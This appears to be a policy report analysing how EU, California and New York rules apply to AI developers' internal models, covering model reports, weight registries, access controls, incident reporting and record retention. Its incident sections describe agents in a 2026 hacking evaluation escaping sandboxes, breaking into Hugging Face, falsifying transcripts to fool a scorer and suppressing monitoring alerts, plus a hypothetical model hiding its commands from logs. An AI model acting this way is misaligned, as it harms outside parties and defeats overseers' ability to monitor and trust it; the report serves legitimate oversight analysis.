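The deadline depends partly on whether a change reaches the market. Suppose that in November 2027 the company lets R1 alter training code without a person's approval. If this undermines the justification, the company must do a new full assessment and update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. It can give R1 the new permission before doing either. If it made an equally risky change to R2 for customers, it would have to finish both before the change reached the market.

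After the company has approved an updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The Code sets no fixed limit on how long that approval can take.

If R2 is still among the company's most capable models on the market, the company must also update the report at least every six months, which means by about 1 March 2028. It can skip this update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if R2's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. The second exception can still apply if the number of internal users grows, although a material change in use can require an update under the general rule.

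The Code also calls for companies to monitor a model after release. CADE reports that at the July meeting the AI Office presented ways to assess risk using data on real-world use. But "post-market monitoring" starts only when a model goes on the market. The company's 184 days of data on R1 would be an obvious source for R2's assessment, but the monitoring duty doesn't clearly require the company to collect that data.

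#### Version numbers and changelogs

Every updated Model Report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the company updated it. An entry for the November change might read: "Version 1.1, 10 December 2027. Revised the account of internal use and safeguards because R1 can now alter training code without approval."

The version number identifies the report rather than the model. Suppose the company retrained R1 slightly in October, kept the name and judged the change immaterial. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the report would then refer to different checkpoints as "R1", and a reader couldn't tell this from the changelog. The documentation form has the same limitation, since its date and version number also identify the document. A company could solve the problem by adding a hash wherever it mentions a version.

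### Reduced duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company doesn't have to repeat all this work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, which Appendix 2 of the Code calls a "safe reference model". If the reference model was released after the Code's publication, the company must have completed the full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the Model Report. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to doubt its safety.

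The new model then has to meet three conditions for each systemic risk in question:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

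If the model qualifies, the company can omit outside evaluations and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It can also skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies on every systemic risk the company has identified. The company still has to send a Model Report explaining how both models meet the criteria.

The company can't use R1 as the safe reference model for R2, because the AI Office has never received a Model Report covering R1. R2 probably scores higher than R1 anyway. After September, R2 could serve as the reference for a smaller, cheaper model that the company trained from it. A version of that smaller model without refusals, like H, would have much more trouble qualifying, because the missing safeguard is a difference that could raise the risk.

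The reference model can also lose its status, for example if the company discovers a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. The company then has six months to find another reference model or to complete the work it had skipped on the newer model.

A company has a modest incentive to tell the AI Office about its internal models, because it can't use a model to justify lighter treatment of a later one unless it has filed a report on the earlier model, even if its staff have a lot of experience with that model.

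### What happens if the company never releases R2

Suppose the company decides in August 2027 that R2 costs too much to serve to the public, and keeps both R1 and R2 for its staff. On the narrow reading of "placing on the market", no version would have reached the market, so the company would owe neither the model documentation nor a Model Report, even if R2 wrote all of the company's software.

On the broader reading, internal use can amount to placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. R1's report would then be due on 1 March 2027, or by 22 March if the AI Office accepted an interim report first. The report would have to include the company's plans for the next six months, so the AI Office would probably learn about R2 while the company was still developing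 it.

Even on the narrow reading, the AI Office would have the company's Framework and the notification about P. In the Framework, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. That estimate could alert the AI Office to a more dangerous model before the company finishes training it, though the company can express the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

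A signatory must also reassess its Framework every 12 months, but this period starts when it places a model on the market. If the company had never released a model in the EU, it would have to reassess the Framework only when it had reason to think that the Framework, or its compliance with it, had become inadequate.

The result is different if R2 reaches the market and the company later trains a new internal model, Q, from scratch. The Commission would treat Q as a separate model because it comes from a separate pre-training run, so R2's report wouldn't automatically have to cover how staff use Q. Q might still appear in the report's section on future plans, as a "more advanced" model or as a tool for developing R2 further. If the company instead trained its next internal model from R2, it would have to treat that model as another version of R2 and keep the existing report up to date. The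 same work by the same staff could therefore produce very different records, depending on how the company had trained the model they used.

### Guidance and public information

Companies have some outside guidance for writing these reports. Chan's brief includes a rubric for judging a model specification. METR (2025) published an example of a Safety and Security Framework for a hypothetical developer, with sections on what a Model Report contains and when to update it. METR drew mainly on the Code but warned that the example might not fully comply with it.

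GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that their evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare. It also finds that these evaluations have focused largely on standard external deployment and have covered other settings, such as "trusted access" programmes, less consistently. A company could easily neglect internal use too if it built its report around tests of the public product. A standard section on internal use, with fields for the version, start date, users and permissions, would partly address these problems with little extra work.

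The public may see much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the signatory makes that judgement first. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. It doesn't have to include the account of past use or the list of versions, so the company could publish an adequate summary of R2's report without mentioning R1 or H.

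Even a firmer duty to publish may not ensure that providers publish a document or make it easy to find. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which is separate from the Model Report. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the research group AIAL assessed 39 of these summaries and counted 20 more as missing. AIAL also had great difficulty finding the ones that existed, including those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral.

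Companies publish general accounts of how they manage internal use. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the Code. Its November article, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats internal deployment as a stage between research and public release. OpenAI describes containing models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour once staff use them. These stages are also the right division for a Model Report, but readers can't learn from a general policy whether or when a particular version went through them.

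## Listing where model weights are stored

Appendix 4.2 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where it stores unreleased weights. The registry is a measure against theft, and a company can keep one without recording how a model was made, who uses it or how it performed in tests. California and New York require no such list, and no other provision in the three sets of rules uses the word "registry".

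Unlike the Model Report, the storage registry doesn't depend on a release date. Signatories must protect a model's weights throughout its lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. The example company's duty therefore begins with P, long before staff start using R1. It also covers checkpoints that nobody has tested or used.

Only signatories take on this duty. The AI Act would still require a provider that hasn't signed, such as Meta, to adequately protect any model with systemic risk, but the provider could do so without a registry.

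### What the list must contain

Software engineers already use the term "model registry" for a catalogue of models and their versions. AWS's *Model inventory management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes one that can also hold training metrics, the owner's name and the approval status. Such a catalogue is much closer to a checkpoint registry than the Code's list is. But a company that keeps an excellent one might still not know that an engineer had copied R1 to a second data centre.

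The Code's wording calls for two fields, device and location, so a row could read "Server 12, Oregon". Those fields aren't enough to meet the stated objective of accountability over all *copies* of stored weights. Suppose Server 12 holds two sets of weights, P and R1, and Server 15 holds only P. If someone copies R1 to Server 15, the list won't change, because both servers are already on it. The company therefore also needs to record which weights each device holds. The Code doesn't specify how to label them, but a hash would be best.

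The example company's list might look like this on 15 March 2027:

| Device | Location | Weights | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main storage cluster | Company data centre, Oregon | P (2b64…), R1 (7f3a…) and 30 checkpoints from R1's training, each with its own hash | Head of infrastructure |
| Servers that run R1 for staff | Rented data centre, Virginia | R1 (7f3a…) | Head of infrastructure |
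| Offline backup | Vault, Nevada | P (2b64…), R1 (7f3a…) | Backup manager |
| Security team's test server | Company office, California | H (c91e…) | Head of security testing |
| Locked server supplied by the company | Outside evaluator's office, London | H (c91e…) | Head of security testing |

The Code doesn't expressly require the last column, but it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a copy without a name.

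The London server is on the list only because it physically holds the weights. The Code mentions several ways to give outside evaluators access to a model after release, including an online interface, company-provided hardware and visits to the company's premises. All three would also work before release. If the evaluator had tested H through an online interface, the list would have no row for the evaluator.

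The list omits most of what an investigator would want to know about these models. It doesn't show that the company trained R1 from P and H from R1, that several hundred engineers use R1, or that H doesn't refuse requests. If the London server disappeared, someone with only this list would know that H was gone but not that it was the most dangerous version to lose. The company may add these details but isn't required to.

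Appendix 4.2 doesn't ask for a history either. Once the company has wiped the London server, it can delete the row.

#### Running copies and rented computers

To run R1, a server loads the weights into working memory, which is erased when the power goes off. It is unclear whether the list needs a separate row for each running copy. A separate provision of the Code refers to "temporary storage" and allows a company to decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only into this kind of memory. It seems sensible to list the servers that can load the weights, because a list that changed whenever a server restarted would be of little use.

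For rented computers, a company depends partly on what the cloud provider tells it. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that Anthropic probably doesn't have access to the cameras or any tamper-proof entry logs for every partner-owned machine that holds its models' weights, and that it would struggle to confirm where those machines physically are. This is a guess about Anthropic, but the example company could easily have the same problem with its Virginia row. The Code requires regular inspections of sites that host weights, to look for unauthorised people or devices, and these would provide some check on what the provider says.

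#### Finding copies that aren't on the list

Signatories must also control access to every device that stores weights and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. An alert should go off if an engineer copies H to a personal laptop, but it might not if someone copies H from one company server to another. The list should show that copy too. The Code sets no interval for checking the list against the devices, so the list could be out of date for some time before anyone noticed.

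### Which weights the duty covers

On 1 September 2027 the company releases R2 as an online service, so customers can use the model but can't download its weights. R2's copies should stay on the list, because Appendix 4.2 implements Commitment 6 of the Code, under which protection continues until anyone can download the weights or the company has securely deleted them. The Code doesn't define "unreleased", so one could argue that R2 is now released and its copies no longer belong on the list. That reading fits poorly with Commitment 6, and it would remove the weights of the company's best product, which a thief would probably want most.

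Deletion has to include every copy. If the company erased R1 from Oregon and Virginia but forgot the copy in the Nevada vault, it would still have to protect R1. A good storage registry makes that mistake less likely.

#### The exemption for less capable models

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download for free, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

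Suppose another developer publishes a model in June 2027 that solves 30% of the example company's hacking tasks, of which R1 solved 15% and H solved 55%. R1 should stay on the list, although the company might claim that only R1 is exempt because the Code's glossary says that comparisons under Commitment 6 concern a single version. The exemption depends on capabilities, and R1's low score largely reflects its refusals, which a thief could train away. H's score is therefore much better evidence of R1's capabilities than R1's own score.

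The Code also doesn't specify how to treat a model that is worse than the downloadable one at most things but better at, say, designing pathogens. Since the Code's provisions are meant to reduce systemic risk, the safer reading is that a model qualifies only if it is weaker in every dangerous ability.

The company could trigger the exemption itself. If it published R2's weights, and R1, H and P were all less capable than R2, it would no longer have to list any of them. The exemption makes sense for preventing theft, but much less sense for investigating internal use, because staff could still be giving R1 access to the company's most sensitive systems.

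#### Adding protection in stages

Measure 6.2 lets a company phase in its security measures as a model becomes more capable. In the August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, the hypothetical developer must be able to stop most attackers from stealing weights before it develops a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours.

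The example company might argue on this basis that P's earliest checkpoints didn't need a full registry. But if it started the registry late, it would have to search for copies that staff had already made.

### Substitutes and what the AI Office sees

A signatory may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective, for example because of how its computer systems are set up. A single storage system that holds all the company's weights, tracks every file and can produce a list of copies on demand should qualify, since it provides the same information.

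A central server that releases the decryption key each time someone opens a copy would be a weaker substitute. Its logs would record where people had used the weights, but not where unopened copies were stored, so the backup in Nevada might never appear in them.

In its Model Report, the company must justify any substitute, describe all its security measures, explain how they meet its Security Goal (a statement of which attackers it intends to stop), and include any available reports from independent security reviews. It doesn't have to include the registry itself. One sentence saying that the company keeps a registry would probably be enough, and on the example's timetable the AI Office might not receive even that until September.

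The AI Office could ask for more. Signatories must keep track of their risk-reduction measures, including the registry, so that they can prove on request that they followed the Code. But the Code's list of detailed descriptions that a signatory must have ready includes safety measures, such as filters, and omits security measures. The AI Office would therefore have to rely on the more general duty to keep track of measures, and it is unclear whether the company would have to hand over the whole registry or could offer an extract. A good reason not to send the registry routinely is that anyone who obtained it would know where to look for the weights.

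### Authorising access and rechecking it

Appendix 4.3 covers access to unreleased weights while they are in use. A signatory must explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication (a login that requires more than a password), and check the permissions at least every six months. If a signatory checks them on 1 March and an engineer changes teams the next day, the engineer could keep access until the next check, due by 1 September.

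The Code counts AI models among possible "insider threats", including a model that copies its own weights out of the company. If R1 can access the servers that hold its weights while it writes infrastructure code, the company should have to authorise this explicitly, as it would for an engineer.

It is less clear whether the duty extends to staff who only send R1 requests and never touch the weights file. But the same appendix calls for limits on the rate of output from these interfaces, and it separately requires the company to restrict the number of people whose access lacks such protections. This suggests that the duty covers ordinary, protected access too. If so, the company would have to authorise all of its several hundred engineers, and the permissions would roughly list R1's potential users. On the narrower reading, the list might have a dozen names.

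Rate limits work because weight files are large. If R1's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief sending out 10 megabytes per second needs a little over two days to steal them. At 100 kilobytes per second, the theft takes about 231 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

A list of authorised users would show only who is allowed to use a model. The Code doesn't require the company to record each person's purpose or to give permission separately for each version, so one entry could let a researcher use both R1 and H. The company also doesn't have to link its list of permissions to its list of storage locations.

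### The weight-security clause in California and New York

In California and New York, a large developer's framework must describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York requires a more detailed description, but neither state requires the description to include the location of any copy.

The clause also covers fewer models than the Code does. California and New York both define a model weight as a parameter *in a frontier model*. P is below the states' threshold, so the clause doesn't cover its weights, even though anyone who stole them would have a model with three-quarters of the training behind R1.

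The state clause is broader on one point because it expressly mentions modification. An insider might alter R1 so that it ignored certain security flaws. A list of locations wouldn't reveal this unless it also included hashes and someone recalculated and compared them.

As with other parts of the framework, the example company would have to keep any specific promise it made, such as to keep an inventory of every copy of its unreleased weights and check the inventory monthly. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, breaking that promise could cost the company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The company may redact details from the published framework to protect its cybersecurity, so the public might not learn whether it had promised an inventory.

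### What developers have said about tracking copies

Developers' public statements tend to describe how they restrict access to weights and stop them from leaving. In May 2025 Anthropic described the protections it had introduced under its ASL-3 Standard, a level of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. They included limits on how much data can leave its systems, control over the software on staff computers, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. These measures make unauthorised copies less likely, but they do not record where authorised copies are stored. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its compliance framework also covers how it protects weights. Google DeepMind added a stricter security standard, "Security Level 2+", to its framework in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

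OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the headings of the Code's Appendix 4. It describes encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as approval by several people and detailed logging. It says that access is limited to authorised staff and that the controls are "subject to regular review", but doesn't mention the Code's six-month maximum. It also doesn't mention a registry of storage locations or a list of copies.

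That omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI does, because the document is a public summary and describes its list of security measures as non-exhaustive. The document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so California law requires OpenAI to comply with what it wrote there about encryption and monitoring. If OpenAI had included the storage registry, keeping one would also have become a duty under state law. Including it wouldn't have helped a thief, since disclosing that a registry exists doesn't reveal where the weights are.

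## Recording and reporting incidents during internal use

If R1 does something alarming while staff are using it, the example company may have to report it. California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents", which mostly means events that kill or injure someone. The EU's Code requires reports of "serious incidents", which include cyberattacks. It also requires a much fuller record of what the model did than either state does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test. That probably counted as an incident under the Code, but a state official said it did not count in California.

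### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature and the New York Legislature define a critical safety incident in the same words, as any of these events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
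4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The company would therefore not have to report the theft of H until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage. It would never have to report the theft of P, because P isn't a frontier model. California encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models but doesn't require it.

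SB 53 has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" in its section on employees who raise safety concerns. This definition also covers theft of weights that leads to property damage, and the model can be any foundation model. If the thief used H to wipe a supplier's servers, the theft would be a critical safety incident under the employee protection rules but not under the reporting rules.

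The fourth kind of incident matters most for internal use, because an incident can qualify without anyone being harmed. Suppose on 10 May 2027 an engineer finds that R1, while rewriting the company's logging software, added a bug that leaves some of its own commands out of the log. The company has to decide whether this was deception or an ordinary mistake, and whether it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the missing commands were harmless, the company could reasonably conclude that the bug doesn't show such a risk. Neither California nor New York requires the company to record a decision not to report.

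The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The Code's reporting deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A signatory would therefore have to report the theft of H even if nobody was injured. It probably wouldn't have to report R1's logging bug, which harmed nobody, though it might have to update the Model Report because of the bug.

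Signatories must track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, so the duty should cover R1 before R2 goes on sale. A company that had never released any version could still dispute whether the EU rules cover purely internal models.

### When reports are due

If the logging bug is a critical safety incident, New York's deadline comes first. The company has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the engineer's discovery at 9 a.m. on 10 May was enough for a reasonable belief, the report is due at 9 a.m. on 13 May. The law doesn't specify which starting point governs when they differ, so using the earlier one would be safer.

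California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which gives the company until 25 May. If it spent a week investigating before concluding that R1 had been deceptive, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 17 May and had until 1 June. That argument is much harder to make in New York, where the law refers to reasonable belief.

Both states also require disclosure within 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That disclosure goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police, not necessarily OES or DIGIT.

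Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the deadline for a signatory's initial report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties.

The time to report runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and it must report even if it only suspects that involvement is reasonably likely. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but doesn't have to.

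A federal reporting system could eventually replace some of these reporting duties. OES and DIGIT may each designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer could then comply by following the federal rule. The developer would still have to send DIGIT copies of its federal reports.

### What the reports contain

California and New York require their reporting forms to ask for the incident's date, why it qualifies, a description of it, and whether it was associated with internal use. A complete report about R1 might read: "10 May 2027. A model deceived us to avoid monitoring, and we believe this increases catastrophic risk. It altered software so that a log omitted some of its commands. Associated with internal use: yes." OES and DIGIT could add a field for the model version, since the laws set only the minimum contents of the forms.

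Neither legislature defined "internal use". A developer whose model misbehaved during a test might answer "no", reasoning that it was evaluating the model, not using it. That would defeat much of the question's purpose, because an official interested in unreleased models might search only for reports marked "yes".

The table compares the state forms with the record that Measure 9.2 of the Code requires.

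| Information | California and New York | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Start and end |
| What happened | Short and plain statement | Chain of events, the harm, and who suffered it |
| Why it qualifies as an incident | Yes | No separate field |
| Whether internal use was involved | Yes | No separate field |
| Model involved | No | Yes |
| Exact checkpoint | No | Not expressly |
| Inputs and outputs | No | Yes, in the root-cause analysis |
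| Safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed | No | Yes, in the root-cause analysis |
| Response | No | Yes, with any recommendations to the authorities |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | No | Yes, if post-market monitoring found them |

The initial report to the AI Office can leave out the root-cause analysis and the related patterns. If the company doesn't yet have some of the other information, it must say so in the report.

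The term "model involved" is imprecise. The company could name the whole family of P, R1, H and R2, or write "R1" without saying which of several checkpoints with that name was running. A good root-cause analysis would be difficult without the exact checkpoint.

### Logging before an incident

Recital (j) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter explains that information about an incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a signatory learns of the incident. Signatories therefore need processes for documenting relevant information before an incident occurs. The recital adds that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

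For R1, this should mean keeping a timestamped log of the instructions it receives, its outputs, the commands it runs, and which checkpoint was running. R1 should not be able to alter the log. If the only copy sat on a server that R1 maintained, the company might discover the bug in May and be unable to tell which commands were missing. The Code doesn't specify any of these fields, so the company has to choose them based on what an incident report would need.

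Measure 9.1, on finding incidents, suits released products better than internal models. It relies on post-market monitoring and outside sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers, and signatories must also make it easier for users and other companies to report problems. These methods would probably not reveal R1's logging bug. For an internal model, the best sources are the company's own logs and staff.

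California and New York have no equivalent to recital (j). A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to commit to keeping detailed logs.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. It also disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

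Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found a way to exchange messages and then reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

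OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as METR. It shows that staff had seen several warning signs:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the hacking evaluation; on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
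| 5 July | Responders found that an internal software service had been under unauthorised administrator control, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in the day before, to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to investigate an evaluation run |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
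| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

Hugging Face had by then detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reports.

#### Whether California's definition covered it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local. He is clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, since there are no reports of deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale.

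It is less clear whether the incident is of the fourth kind. The agents did subvert OpenAI's controls. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of assigned practice targets, not deception of OpenAI or attacks on outsiders.

It is less clear that the agents used deception against their developer. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified entries METR found were small trials, meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly expected to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence that its models tried to thwart human reviewers. But if a company relies on automated checks, a model that fools them has deceived the company, so the lack of a human target shouldn't settle the question.

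The other disputed element is whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which is some evidence that it did. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and a break-in of this size causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings on falsified transcripts. If those findings changed the answer, OpenAI's 15-day reporting period would arguably have started when it learned of the falsification.

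The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also describes the incident as outside SB 53 and reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

#### Whether the Code covered it

The Code applies more clearly. OpenAI has signed it, and a cyberattack on another company's production systems is a good example of a serious cybersecurity breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was on the market, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the duty simply by arguing that the EU rules exclude internal models.

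OpenAI had evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. But if the unauthorised control that responders found on 5 July was itself a serious breach, and they knew or reasonably suspected that agents were responsible, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that a breach confined to one internal service wasn't serious.

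The Code doesn't require signatories to publish their incident reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI sent one. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce the duty in July, though by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI about safety incidents.

The earlier warnings show a problem with any deadline that depends on what a company knows. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July, although other staff had seen one in May. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour reporting period might have started when an on-call engineer had enough facts, even if nobody senior did. OpenAI has since begun writing rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour and who can stop an evaluation. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something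 concerning.

#### The records investigators had

Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. By matching messages to transcripts, they could trace how individual agents had joined the attack.

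The records had several gaps:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct them, using 20 exact times from OpenAI as a check.
- Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because of resets in the testing environment. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
- Agents also communicated elsewhere, and the main copy didn't include those messages.
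- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained powers that could have let them edit or delete entries. METR thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.
- METR couldn't run the main research model to see how it behaved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

These gaps closely match the warning in recital (j) about information that is lost, overwritten or fragmented. The last gap has a good justification, since restricting access to the model made another attack less likely, but the restriction also prevented METR from testing explanations on the weights involved.

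The two accounts also seem to conflict about the logs. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw, but METR found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. OpenAI's statement may refer to earlier training runs or to different logs. An incident file should therefore record which log each piece of evidence came from.

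METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence and its scope. Its first set of transcripts had about 285 entries, and it substantially revised its findings after OpenAI supplied more. OpenAI's response, its safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. The material was far too much for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. METR acknowledged that a model involved in the attack might have misled it.

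OpenAI could investigate the causes itself because it had kept records of training runs that nobody had treated as incidents at the time. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Measure 9.2 calls for this kind of root-cause analysis.

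The company's records of its own decisions are less visible. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, objects that the company's account includes essentially no verbatim reasoning from models or employees. Readers learn that on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation on 27 June, but not why.

A checkpoint registry would have helped with containment. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. It then found another checkpoint from the same family still running, and shut it down on 29 July. A complete list of the family's checkpoints and their users should have revealed this checkpoint at once.

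METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. None of the three sets of rules requires an independent investigation.

Officials in other states had to seek the evidence directly. Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Park reports that fifteen attorneys general, none from California or New York, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model, although OpenAI describes it as an internal research model.

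### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any resulting profits.

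SB 53 does not appear to be one of the grounds for the suit, since neither Xinhua nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions it. It could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of SB 53 might count as one. Bonta may have preferred the older law because it also covers unfair and fraudulent practices and does not require proof of a catastrophic risk.

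Some of the allegations come close to SB 53's fourth kind of incident. Boone quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". It also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively in ordinary internal use, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply, and the main remaining question would be whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

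The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI evidently kept good enough records to count them. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone or the incident also fits one of the other definitions. California appears to have obtained the higher figure through an investigation that Bonta's office announced in September, not through incident reports.

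OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Those reports give information about July, but METR didn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, so its findings can't resolve the dispute over the other incidents.

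## Setting how long each record is kept

OpenAI could look for the causes of the July break-in partly because it still had records of old training runs. None of the three sets of rules specifies how long to keep training logs, and none requires anyone to keep a model's weights. The only retention period that California and New York expressly set is five years, for information that a developer removes from a published document. The Code requires signatories to keep technical documentation for at least ten years and incident files for at least five.

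### Redacted text in California and New York

In California and New York, a developer may redact parts of its framework or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the developer can without revealing what it is protecting. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The wording of the two states' laws is nearly identical.

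Suppose the example company's framework explains how it monitors R1, and the company redacts a paragraph listing the commands that trigger an alert. It has to keep the unredacted text. If it had never written the paragraph, it would have nothing to keep, so a developer that drafts vaguely has a lighter duty than one that drafts candidly and then redacts.

The clause does not cover raw test data. R2's transparency report only has to summarize the risk assessments, so the transcripts of the hacking tests never appear in it and the company has nothing to redact. If the company included a table of scores and redacted it, it would have to keep the table but not the transcripts.

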